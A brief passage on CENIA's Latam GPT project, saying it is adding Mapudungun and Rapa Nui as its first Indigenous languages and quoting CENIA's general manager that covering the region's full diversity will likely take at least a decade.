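The first Indigenous languages CENIA has chosen to add are Mapudungun and Rapa Nui, according to Latin America Reports' *Latam GPT*. Rapa Nui, the Polynesian language of Easter Island, has a few thousand speakers. CENIA's general manager told Brookings that representing the region's full diversity would probably take at least a decade.
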